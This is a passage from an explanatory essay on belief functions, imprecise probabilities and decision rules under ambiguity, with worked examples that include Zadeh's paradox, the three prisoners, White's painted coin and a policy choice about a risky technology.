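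In a reply that Fioretti reports, Haenni questioned whether the diagnoses exclude each other, since a patient can have meningitis and concussion at once. If you read Doctor A's 0.99 as support for meningitis with or without another condition, and read Doctor B's numbers the same way, the two opinions don't conflict. Dempster's rule then gives a Belief of 0.99 in meningitis, 0.99 in concussion and about 0.02 in a tumour. This may well be the best way to handle a real patient's case, but *DSmT*, a paper proposing a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a different problem, because Zadeh's diagnoses did exclude each other. Haenni's reply doesn't help with questions whose answers are exclusive, such as which of two people fired a single shot.

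### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop Bayesian methods for AI, reviewed the problems of belief functions in *Reasoning With Belief Functions* (1990). He liked them as a language for describing evidence. According to Shafer, his main complaint was that Belief in a statement is the probability that the evidence proves it, whereas we should care about the probability that the statement is true given the evidence.

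Shafer replied that people sometimes cannot construct a convincing probability that the statement is true. He also disliked the phrase "probability of provability". In this exchange, Betty reported that a tree had fallen on his car, and because she was 90% reliable, his Belief that one had fallen was 0.9. But if he listened to such witnesses all his life, they would not prove 90% of the time that a tree had fallen on his car, because they would not always report that one had.

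Shafer conceded that Pearl's objection is convincing when you have evidence for all the probabilities in a full model. In the version of the murder with ten equally likely suspects, for example, you can calculate the probability that Mustard is guilty, so there is no good reason to settle for a Belief.

The discussion also covered an old puzzle about three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl. The authorities have picked one of them at random for execution and will release the other two. Art persuades a guard who knows the choice to name another prisoner who will be released. The guard names Carl.

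Art starts with a mass of 1/3 on each prisoner. When this is combined with "not Carl", Dempster's rule removes Carl's share and rescales the rest, so Art's Belief that he will die rises to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. Art could have predicted this rise before he asked, so he seems to have made his prospects worse just by asking.

The right answer depends on how the guard chooses between Bob and Carl when Art is the one who will die. Suppose he then names Carl with probability q. If Bob is to die, he has to name Carl. Once he has done so, the probability that Art will die is

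(1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3) = q / (1 + q),

which lies between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives Art a Belief and a Plausibility of 1/2, the top of this range, with no sign that anything is unknown.

Shafer agreed that the rule should not be used here. The guard will never name Art, so his choice of what to reveal is biased, which violates the independence condition. Bayesians who simply update on "Carl will go free" make the same mistake. This defence is consistent, but the user has to notice the bias because the calculation does not reveal it. The conflict is only 1/3, which is too low to trigger a warning based on high conflict.

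Pearl concluded from such cases that if your belief in something will rise whether you learn B or "not B", it should have risen already. Shafer found this principle attractive only when you know in advance that you will learn one or the other. Everyday evidence often arrives unexpectedly, and then there may be no fixed pair of things you might have learned.

### Where else can the conflict go?

Other rules start with the same products as Dempster's but differ in how they treat the conflict, which is 0.6 in the Peacock and Scarlett example.

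| Rule | Mustard | Plum | "Mustard or Plum" | Uncommitted | Empty set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

Ronald Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and assigns it to the whole frame. For Zadeh's patient, this gives the tumour 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 uncommitted. This avoids false certainty, but it also discards the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely, because the tumour's Plausibility is now 1.

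The rule of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade keeps more information than Yager's. When two sources contradict each other, it assumes that one of them is right and assigns the product of their masses to "one or the other". *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares the rules on a milder version of Zadeh's case, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. Yager's rule leaves 0.99 uncommitted. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.81 on "one doctor's favourite or the other's", which is close to what most people would conclude.

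PCR5 splits each contradictory product between the two answers in proportion to the masses assigned to them. It therefore divides the 0.6 almost equally between Peacock, with a mass of 0.8, and Scarlett, with 0.75. Fioretti says people generally like PCR5 because it gives sensible results.

The result of Yager's rule also depends on the order in which you combine the evidence. Suppose a third witness, Mrs White, is 60% reliable and accuses Mustard.

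- If you combine Peacock with Scarlett and then add White, Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.59.
- If you combine Peacock with White and then add Scarlett, it is 0.23.

In the first order, the early conflict becomes ignorance, and White's testimony then turns most of that ignorance into support for Mustard. In the second, Peacock and White first build a strong case, and Scarlett's testimony then turns most of it into ignorance. Multiplying all three mass functions together and moving the conflict to ignorance only once, at the end, avoids the problem and gives 0.23. Dempster's rule gives 0.74 in any order.

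The disjunctive rule, which Cuzzolin describes, is still more cautious. It assumes only that at least one source is right, even when they agree, and it multiplies their Beliefs. If Peacock and Scarlett both accuse Mustard, Belief that he did it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is lower than either witness gives alone. The rule makes sense if you suspect that one of them is lying and don't know which, but not if you want agreement to strengthen a conclusion.

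### Answers that nobody has listed

A frame of discernment is assumed to contain the true answer. Philippe Smets dropped this assumption in his version of the theory, the transferable belief model. He left the conflicting mass on the empty set, which contains no answers, instead of rescaling. One can read this mass as a sign that the true answer is not in the frame. In Zadeh's case, the empty set gets 0.9999, which suggests that the patient has a fourth condition.

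That is a reasonable suspicion if both doctors are excellent and their tests were sound. But conflict can also mean that a source is wrong. The 0.6 in the murder case is no reason to suspect anyone other than Mustard or Plum, because the obvious explanation is that at least one witness is unreliable. The calculation is the same in both cases, so you need to know more about the sources to choose between the explanations.

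Shafer did not think his theory required a complete list of answers. An analyst can add an answer such as "something we haven't thought of" and treat it as compatible with every piece of evidence. Peacock's testimony then supports "Mustard or something we haven't thought of", and Scarlett's supports "Plum or something we haven't thought of". The two share only the extra answer, so it receives the 0.6 and nothing needs rescaling. This gives the same result as Smets's rule but makes the assumption easier to see, because the analyst has to decide whether the evidence against the listed answers also counts against the extra one.

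Fioretti goes further than Smets. He rejects a catch-all answer because it lets people ignore disturbing clues. Instead, he puts mass on the empty set to represent the fear that something unimagined will happen, and he allows new evidence to include such mass from the start. For him, mass on the whole frame represents suspended judgement about the possibilities that people have listed. When conflict pushes the mass on the empty set past some threshold, the investigator should stop recalculating and look for new hypotheses, as Sherlock Holmes does when small clues do not fit.

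Fioretti has no general value for this threshold. Experiments have estimated it only in particular settings, and he expects it to differ between people. His approach also detects a gap in the list only if the sources disagree. If every witness wrongly accuses Mustard and the real killer was a stranger whom nobody saw, the conflict is zero. Similarly, a whole profession can overlook the same danger without producing any conflict.

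In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that harms from frontier AI, the most advanced AI systems, pose a problem beyond Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can list all the events that would need probabilities. They divide harmful events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose to keep moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost.

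Their template is an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. In one scenario, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing caesium-137, and specified the street corner in Atlanta and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who relies on history and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. If the risk has an expected frequency of λ per year and an average loss of ξ, the analyst underestimates the expected annual loss by (1 − π)λξ. For a $50 billion disaster expected once a century, and π = 0.2, the underestimate is 0.8 × 0.01 × $50 billion = $400 million a year. But the formula uses the underwriters' estimates as the benchmark, so it can't show that those estimates are accurate. Elsewhere, Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if anxious underwriters exaggerate.

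The unimagined events still have no estimate. The paper leaves them out of the comparison because neither analyst can detect them, and it warns that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. But writing scenarios can reveal a gap that all the experts share, which measuring their disagreement cannot do.

### Experts who share their evidence

Suppose two experts have read the same articles, and each gives a 20% probability that a new chemical is toxic. Dempster's rule treats their estimates as separate pieces of evidence against toxicity and gives

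(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.059.

But the second expert has added no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at about 20% instead of falling to 6%.

Logarithmic pooling does this. It raises each expert's probability for an answer to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1:

p(x) is proportional to p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

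With equal weights and a yes-or-no question, this means taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Two estimates of 20% combine to 20%. If one expert says 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the other says 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the pooled odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. A simple average would be 35%.

The method has an attractive property called external Bayesianity. If the experts agree on how strongly new evidence favours each answer, pooling their probabilities and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose the experts at 20% and 50% learn of a test result that is four times as likely if the chemical is toxic as if it is not.

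| Method | Update each expert, then pool | Pool, then update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic pooling | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Simple average | 65.0% | 68.3% |

With simple averages, a panel's conclusion depends on whether it meets before or after the test. Lohn defines external Bayesianity as a different property, that the order in which experts are combined does not matter. If you pool two experts equally and then pool the result equally with a third, the third gets half the total weight. The order therefore matters unless you adjust the weights.

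Lohn also applies logarithmic pooling to confidence triplets. When he pools two hypothetical experts who each assign 0.7 to ignorance, the combined ignorance stays at 0.7, while Dempster's rule lowers it to about 0.5.

Logarithmic pooling also puts the tumour at 100% in Zadeh's example. It raises each doctor's probabilities to a positive power and multiplies them, so any diagnosis that either doctor gave a probability of zero stays at zero, which leaves only the tumour. A simple average would give meningitis and concussion 49.5% each and the tumour 1%.

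Most real experts share only part of their evidence. Dempster's rule then counts the shared part twice, while logarithmic pooling underweights what each expert has found separately. If you know which evidence overlaps, you can judge that part once and combine the rest as independent, as with the butler's story. If you don't, Cuzzolin suggests using intervals of belief functions, so that the answer reflects the uncertainty about the sources.

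## How do sets of probabilities and related models represent ignorance?

Someone whose evidence fits several probabilities equally well can keep all of them. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi represented a person's state of belief by a set of probability functions, each obeying the ordinary rules of probability. He called this a credal set. It has one member if the person's evidence settles every probability, and it contains every possible probability function if the person knows nothing.

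Levi thought that people could decline to give a single probability out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one, and not only because they are unsure of their own minds. Readers usually attribute a different view to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote as if each person had a precise probability function in a "black box" and could observe it only indirectly. On that view, a set of probabilities describes what you have found out about your own credences.

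### A committee with precise opinions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce compared a credal set to a committee and credited the comparison to Adam Elga. Each member has a precise credence in everything, the members disagree, and you believe whatever they all agree on.

Suppose three members consider whether an untested chemical is toxic to fish, and their credences are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The lower probability of "toxic" is 0.2 and the upper probability is 0.6. In general,

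lower probability of X = the smallest p(X) for any p in the set

upper probability of X = the largest p(X) for any p in the set = 1 − lower probability of "not X"

When new evidence arrives, each probability function in the set is updated separately by Bayes' rule, and any function that gave the evidence a probability of zero is dropped. For example, if three functions give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 that a chemical is toxic, and a test result is four times as likely for a toxic chemical as for a harmless one, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.8 and 0.86, so the range moves from 0.2–0.6 to 0.5–0.86.

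The probabilities in a set can come from actual predictors. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) point out in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that machine learning researchers typically build lower probabilities from the outputs of several predictors.

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the approach its usual name, interpreted the two numbers as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the chemical is toxic. Your lower probability is the most you would pay for the ticket, and your upper probability is the least you would sell it for. With the original committee, you would buy at 20 cents and sell at 60, and at prices in between you would do neither. Bruno de Finetti, who helped develop the standard view, had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a given price must be willing to sell at it, which makes the two prices equal.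 Without that assumption, a person's buying prices are consistent with each other exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* sets out this result.

A range can also arise when the probability of each individual event is known precisely. Say a plant has two safety valves, and each fails in an emergency with probability 0.1. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the probability that both valves fail could be anything from 0 (they never fail together) to 0.1 (they always do). Assuming the valves fail independently gives 0.01, a tenth of the upper limit. In general, if two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q).

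The full set of probability functions also doesn't depend on how you describe the question. Suppose you know only that a 100-kilometre journey took between one and two hours. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, you give a probability of 1/2 to a journey of less than 90 minutes. The average speed must have been between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and if you spread your credence evenly over the speeds instead, the same statement gets 2/3. The full set gives it a range of 0 to 1 under either description. Climate scientists face the same choice between descriptions with ice in clouds, which they can describe by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up.

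Levi also required the set to include every weighted average of any two probability functions in it, because he saw the averages as possible compromises. But an average can lose a property that both functions share. Suppose two functions treat a pair of events as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their equal average gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives the two occurring together a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

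A lower and an upper probability also leave out much of the information in the set. In an example adapted from *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013), a company will build a factory in town A, B or C. You know that A and B are equally probable, and that each has a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. You then learn that the company has rejected C. Every distribution in the set now gives A a probability of exactly 1/2. If you had recorded only the ranges, you would have lost the fact that A and B are equally probable, and could say only that A's probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

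### Possibility, surprise and probability boxes

Several other models are closely related to belief functions, as the earlier example about commercial fusion shows. In that example, an engineering study led to a mass of 0.2 on "middle" (2040 to 2060), 0.5 on "middle or late", and 0.3 on "early, middle or late". These masses gave plausibilities of 0.3 for early, 1 for middle and 0.8 for late.

Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, gives each answer a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. At least one answer must get 1, and a set of answers is as possible as its most possible member, so "early or late" gets 0.8. These degrees are the Plausibilities of a belief function whose masses are assigned to nested sets, as in this example.

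The British economist G. L. S. Shackle, who doubted that probabilities suit decisions people make only once, proposed measuring how surprised you would be if something happened, which he called potential surprise. Several rival answers can all have a surprise of zero, which means only that you see nothing against them. If surprise is measured from 0 to 1 and the masses are again nested, the surprise of an answer equals the Belief that it is false. Early fusion would have a surprise of 0.7, late fusion 0.2 and middle fusion 0.

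A probability box sets lower and upper limits on the probability that a quantity, such as a date or the load on a beam, is below each possible value. In a box for the date of the first commercial fusion plant, the probability is between 0 and 0.3 for a date before 2040 and between 0.2 and 1 for a date by the end of 2060. Any probability box can be rewritten as a belief function with masses on intervals.

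### One belief function, two ways to update

Every belief function also defines a credal set, the set of all probability functions that give each statement at least its Belief. Fagin and Halpern recall the theorem that Belief is the lower probability of this set and Plausibility is its upper probability. So the two models agree until new evidence arrives, after which they can give different values.

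The puzzle of the three prisoners, in which a guard tells Art that Carl will go free, shows how. Before the guard speaks, Art's evidence gives these masses:

- 1/3 on "Bob will die and the guard names Carl"
- 1/3 on "Carl will die and the guard names Bob"
- 1/3 on "Art will die and the guard names Bob or Carl"

The story doesn't specify how to divide the last mass. Each distribution in the credal set corresponds to a different division, set by its value of q, the probability that the guard names Carl if Art is to die. The earlier formula, q/(1 + q), then gives that distribution's new probability that Art will die.

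| How the guard chooses if Art is to die | Probability that Art will die |
| --- | --- |
| never names Carl | 0 |
| picks at random | 1/3 |
| always names Carl | 1/2 |
| unknown | 0 to 1/2 |

The credal set gives the last row. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, because it moves the whole of the undivided mass onto "Art will die and the guard names Carl". For a statement A and new evidence E, the upper limits are

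member by member: Pl(A and E) / [Pl(A and E) + Bel(not A and E)] = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2

Dempster's rule: Pl(A and E) / Pl(E) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

and the lower limits are

member by member: Bel(A and E) / [Bel(A and E) + Pl(not A and E)] = 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0

Dempster's rule: 1 − Pl(not A and E) / Pl(E) = 1 − (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

Fagin and Halpern explain the second answer by supposing that the guard names Carl whenever he can, which would make the probability from Dempster's rule correct. But with such a guard, hearing "Bob" would prove that Carl was going to die, and Art would know he was safe. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) shows that no single habit of the guard's can justify the 1/2 that Dempster's rule gives whether he names Bob or Carl. Anyone who bets by these numbers, before and after the guard speaks, can end up certain to lose money, which Gong and Meng call a sure loss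 in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017).

You can't always read Belief and Plausibility as bounds on a probability. Before the guard speaks, they are bounds, and the probability that he will name Carl is between 1/3 and 2/3. After Art updates by Dempster's rule, his Belief and Plausibility that he will die are both 1/2, but the probability is 1/3 if the guard picks at random. Similarly, the Belief in the example of Betty's fallen limb was 0.9, but the probability was about 0.47 in the fuller model.

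Fagin and Halpern advise deciding first what the numbers mean. If they are limits on a probability, they recommend updating every member of the credal set. If the numbers measure evidence, as Shafer intended, Dempster's rule is more appropriate. The range it gives is never wider than the range from updating the credal set, and a user who mistakes it for limits on the probability will often be overconfident.

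With their own method, the results can depend on the order of the evidence if you keep only the new Belief and Plausibility after each piece and discard the credal set behind them. Dempster's rule doesn't have this problem, and neither does their method if you keep the whole credal set.

### White's painted coin

Every member of Art's credal set initially gave him a 1/3 chance of dying. The range became 0 to 1/2 when the guard named Carl, and it would have done the same if the guard had named Bob. Oddly, Art's opinion was bound to become less precise whichever name he heard, an effect statisticians call dilation.

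The philosopher Roger White published a starker case in 2010. He picks a statement X that you know nothing about, though he knows whether it is true. On the heads side of a fair coin he writes "X" or "not X", whichever is true, and he writes the other on the tails side. He then paints over the heads and tails designs, leaving the writing visible, so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

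Before the toss, every member of your committee says 1/2. Consider a member whose credence in X is x. "X" faces up if X is true and the coin lands heads, which has a probability of x/2, or if X is false and the coin lands tails, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

p(heads | "X" faces up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Since you know nothing about X, the members' values of x cover everything from 0 to 1, and so do their new credences in heads. If you had seen "not X" instead, each member's credence in heads would have become 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1. So whichever side you see, your credence in heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range.

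White thought this showed that something was wrong with credal sets, because the side facing up seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. He also appealed to the Reflection Principle, which says that your credence now should match what you expect it to be later. If you know you will soon have a range of 0 to 1, it seems you should have that range already, which is absurd for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

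The first complaint has a good answer. A member who is certain of X would know, on seeing "X", that the coin had landed heads, so the side facing up is relevant to that member. It is irrelevant only to members who give X exactly 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, point out that there is no dilation if you know that the two events are independent, because then every member thinks the evidence is irrelevant and none changes their credence. A complete account of when dilation occurs has been harder to find, and Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's general results were false.

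Joyce and others answer the second complaint by looking at the members of the set one at a time. A member with a credence of 0.9 in X will have a credence in heads of 0.9 if "X" faces up and 0.1 if "not X" does. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 1/2, as Reflection requires. The two final ranges look the same, but they come from different sets. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that this answer isn't enough, because Joyce's account and Reflection together can still lead to inconsistent beliefs. He concludes that the account's defenders must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

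Dilation seems much less strange in an example from Gong and Meng. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, are in a clinical trial that will randomly give one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the chance that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. Then you learn that Tang is getting treatment I. If you have no idea which treatment is better, you now have no idea who will do better. The 1/2 came entirely from the random assignment, so it no longer applies once you know the assignment. White's coin has the same structure, with whether X is true in place of which treatment is better. A Bayesian who gives each treatment an even chance of being better would stay at 1/2, but this again treats ignorance as if it were known odds.

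Gong and Meng add that how much dilation matters depends on what the range is for. If the range is an estimate of a true probability, dilation is a serious defect, since people usually collect data to narrow the estimate. If the ends of the range are buying and selling prices, a wider range only means that you accept fewer bets. In either case, the width of a range can't be a general measure of what Keynes called the weight of evidence, because dilation widens the range as evidence comes in.

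One response is to add another level to the model. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) allows confidences about confidences and argues, partly from a conjecture, that the most informed level then implies credences that effectively don't dilate.

### Can someone who knows nothing learn?

In White's case, a precise credence becomes a range too easily. But ordinary evidence can't narrow a range of 0 to 1, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

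Return to the untested chemical, and let the committee contain every credence in "toxic" from 0 to 1. A test gives a result that has probability a if the chemical is toxic and b if it is harmless, neither of them zero. A member whose credence was x now has

new credence = ax / [ax + b(1 − x)].

The new credence is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. In between, it rises smoothly with x, so the set's members still cover every credence from 0 to 1, as they did before the test.

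Removing probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 from the set doesn't help. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if the chemical is toxic as if it isn't, and ten independent tests all give that result. Together, the results multiply the odds of toxicity by about a million. A starting probability of one in a billion rises to about one in a thousand, but a starting probability of one in a quadrillion rises only to about one in a billion. However strong the evidence is, the set contains some starting probabilities low enough to stay close to 0.

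With Dempster's rule, you can learn from this starting point. If all your mass is on "toxic or harmless" and a witness who is 90% reliable says that the chemical is toxic, your Belief in toxicity rises from 0 to 0.9. But as in Betty's case, the calculation uses the witness's reliability without adjusting for how common toxic chemicals are.

Gong and Meng compare Dempster's rule with updating a credal set, using a puzzle from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, you have no idea who will win, and somebody tosses a fair coin. A witness then tells you that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's rule narrows the boxer's chance of having won from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2. Updating the credal set leaves the boxer's chance anywhere between 0 and 1, and widens the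 chance of heads from exactly 1/2 to that same range. Dempster's rule is right if the coin somehow decided the fight, but the credal set's answer is easier to defend if the witness merely saw two results that happened to match.

Gong and Meng show that neither of these rules both learns from total ignorance and never leads to a sure loss, though it would be reasonable to want a rule that does. The geometric rule, a third option that keeps only the masses that guarantee what you have learned, doesn't do both either. In the prisoners' case, it gives Art no chance of dying, whichever prisoner the guard names.

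Walley was not troubled by inertia, since he thought that complete ignorance was a rather trivial state and that nobody should expect a model of it to be useful in practice. The philosopher Susanna Rinard went further and argued that a range of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) instead looked for a solution in constraints on the credal set as a whole.

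Another proposal is to dismiss members who gave very low probabilities to what actually happened. Suppose each of the ten tests gives its result with probability 0.8 if the chemical is toxic and 0.2 if it is harmless. If you dismiss everyone who gave the ten results less than a tenth of the probability that the most successful member gave them, you lose the members who began with a probability of toxicity below about 0.1. The rest end above 0.9999. This solves the problem for strong evidence, but the same cutoff dismisses nobody after a single test, and nothing in the theory justifies choosing a tenth.

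### Starting from near-ignorance

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, starts with a committee that can learn. It applies to repeated trials, such as tosses of a bent coin or launches of a rocket. Each member begins as if they had already seen s trials, and a fraction t of those had failed. The members disagree about t, which can be anything between 0 and 1, but they share the same s. After N real trials with n failures, a member's probability that the next trial will fail is

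(n + st) / (N + s),

so the committee's range runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). Walley favoured values of s of about 1 or 2. With s = 2, the results are:

| Trials | Failures | Range for the next trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 to 0.01 |

The range for the first trial is as wide as it can be, but it narrows quickly because no member's opening opinion carries much weight. The committee that couldn't learn about the chemical included people whose opening opinions would outweigh any amount of evidence. Here, every opening opinion counts for only two trials, so 20 real trials outweigh it ten to one. The width of the range is s/(N + s), so in this model the width does track the amount of evidence.

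The evidence doesn't determine the shared value of s, so it has to be assumed. With s = 1, the upper limit after 20 successes is 0.048, about half the limit with s = 2. A Bayesian who starts with equal credence in every failure rate uses the member of the set with s = 2 and t = 1/2, and gives the next trial a 1/22 chance of failing, or about 0.045. The model therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of a single prior with a milder one, the choice of s, whose effect on the answer is easy to calculate.

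The larger difficulty is that Walley's formula requires comparable trials. Elga imagined a stranger who comes up to you in the street and pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. With two tubes in three draws, the formula gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But it treats the stranger's choices as repetitions of one process with a stable frequency, and you have no reason to think they are.

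Deciding which past cases to count is a more serious problem for a new technology. Suppose companies have released 20 advanced AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. If all 20 releases are comparable to the next one, the probability that the next one causes a catastrophe is between 0 and 0.09. But if the next model has abilities that most of the earlier ones lacked, perhaps only five releases are comparable, and the upper limit is 2/7, or 0.29. If none are, the range is 0 to 1. The choice of reference class, the group of past cases from which you take a frequency, therefore affects the range far more than whether s is 1 or 2.

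The formula also keeps the lower limit at 0 until the first catastrophe, however alarming the other evidence is. You could model the dispute about comparability by having some committee members count all 20 releases and others count none, but the committee's range would again be 0 to 1, because the members who count none cover that whole range by themselves.

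## How can one choose an action without a single probability?

Calculating expected utility requires one probability for each outcome. If you have only a range of probabilities, an option may look good at one end and terrible at the other, and you need a further rule to compare it with the alternatives. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules, which can lead to opposite choices on the same evidence.

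Suppose a government must decide what to do about a new technology that may have a hidden flaw, one that would cause a catastrophe once the technology is widely used. The evidence supports only a range of 0.01 to 0.30 for the probability of catastrophe. The government can proceed, proceed with safeguards that limit the damage, or halt, in which case a flaw does no harm. The illustrative payoffs below are in units of utility, with halting set at zero.

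| Option | Payoff without catastrophe | Payoff with catastrophe | Expected payoff at 0.01 | Expected payoff at 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −23 |
| Safeguards | 6 | −40 | 5.54 | −7.8 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected payoff is 10 − 110p for proceeding and 6 − 46p for safeguards. Proceeding is best when p is below 0.0625, safeguards are best from there to about 0.13, and halting is best above that. The evidence doesn't settle which range p falls in.

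### Worst cases and best cases

Maxmin expected utility judges each option by its lowest expected payoff and picks the option for which this is highest. If E_p(f) is the expected utility of option f under the probability function p, the rule is to choose the f with the largest value of

min E_p(f), over all p in the credal set.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for this rule in 1989. The lowest values in the example are −23, −7.8 and 0, so the government chooses the option with 0, which is to halt. Maxmin also produces the common choices from Ellsberg's urn, where people prefer the bets with more winning marbles in the worst case.

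If you have a mass function, you don't need to search the credal set. The range in the example matches the confidence triplet [0.01, 0.70, 0.29], with 0.01 on catastrophe, 0.70 on no catastrophe and 0.29 uncommitted. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the ways of choosing from such masses. For the worst case, you multiply each mass by the worst payoff among the answers it covers, and add up the results. The worst case for proceeding is

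(0.01 × −100) + (0.70 × 10) + (0.29 × −100) = −23,

which is also the minimum over the credal set. The two methods always agree. If you use the best payoff for each mass instead, the uncommitted 0.29 counts as 0.29 × 10, and the total is 8.9. Someone who goes by best cases therefore proceeds.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing the two:

value of f = α × (worst case) + (1 − α) × (best case),

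where α is a pessimism index between 0 and 1. The government proceeds if α is below 0.18, adopts safeguards if it is between 0.18 and 0.42, and halts if it is higher. In this example, choosing α amounts to choosing the probability 0.01 + 0.29α, because a catastrophe is the worse outcome for both of the risky options. Strat even read α as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly.

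Jean-Yves Jaffray gave the best-known defence of this kind of rule for belief functions. As Denœux explains, Jaffray extended the usual axioms of expected utility to mass functions and added another axiom. It states that, when you know nothing else, a set of outcomes A is at least as good as a set B if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best. The value of uncommitted mass then depends only on the worst and best outcomes it covers. But the axioms don't determine how pessimistic to be, and they even allow α to vary with the outcomes at stake.

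### Regret

Under minimax regret, you choose the option whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is the highest expected payoff available minus the option's own.

Proceeding has a largest regret of 23, at a probability of 0.30, where halting would have been better. Adopting safeguards has a largest regret of 7.8, also at 0.30. Halting has a largest regret of 8.9, at a probability of 0.01, because it gives up the gains from proceeding. The government adopts safeguards because their largest regret is the lowest of the three.

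Ronald Yager's version for belief functions gives a different answer. It measures regret against the option that would have been best if you had known whether the catastrophe would happen. Without a catastrophe, the regrets are 0 for proceeding, 4 for safeguards and 10 for halting. With one, they are 100, 40 and 0. For each option, multiplying each mass by the largest regret it allows and adding the results gives totals of 30, 14.8 and 9.9, so the government halts because that option has the lowest total. Either version can reasonably use the name, and the choice between them depends on whether you would regret misjudging the probability of a catastrophe or misjudging whether one would happen.

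Regret also depends on options that you don't choose. Suppose the government could also halt and build defences against other countries' use of the technology, with a payoff of −5 without a catastrophe and 20 with one. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.30, this option has an expected payoff of 2.5, which raises the largest regret for safeguards from 7.8 to 10.3. The largest regret is still 8.9 for halting alone, and it is 13.65 for halting with defences. Minimax regret over the credal set now picks halting alone over safeguards, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Denœux shows the same effect in a choice between stocks.

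### Rules that leave several options open

Levi did not think that a person with a credal set always had to rank every option. He called an option E-admissible if at least one probability function in the set gives it the highest expected utility:

f is E-admissible if, for some p in the set, E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every available option g.

All three options in the example pass this test. Levi allowed further tests to choose between E-admissible options, such as comparing their worst outcomes, which would again favour halting.

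Walley's rule, maximality, is more permissive. It rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. Suppose the safeguards are more expensive, which lowers their payoff without a catastrophe from 6 to 3. They are now better than halting only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.07, and better than proceeding only if it is above 0.10. At every probability in the range, at least one alternative is better than the safeguards, so they are not E-admissible. Maximality still permits them because neither alternative is better across the whole range.

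Mogensen (2019) explains in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality can permit an option that no member of the committee would choose, while E-admissibility avoids this but can forbid an option because of what else is available. For example, the expensive safeguards are E-admissible when the only alternative is proceeding, or the only alternative is halting, but not when both alternatives are available.

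### Smooth ambiguity aversion

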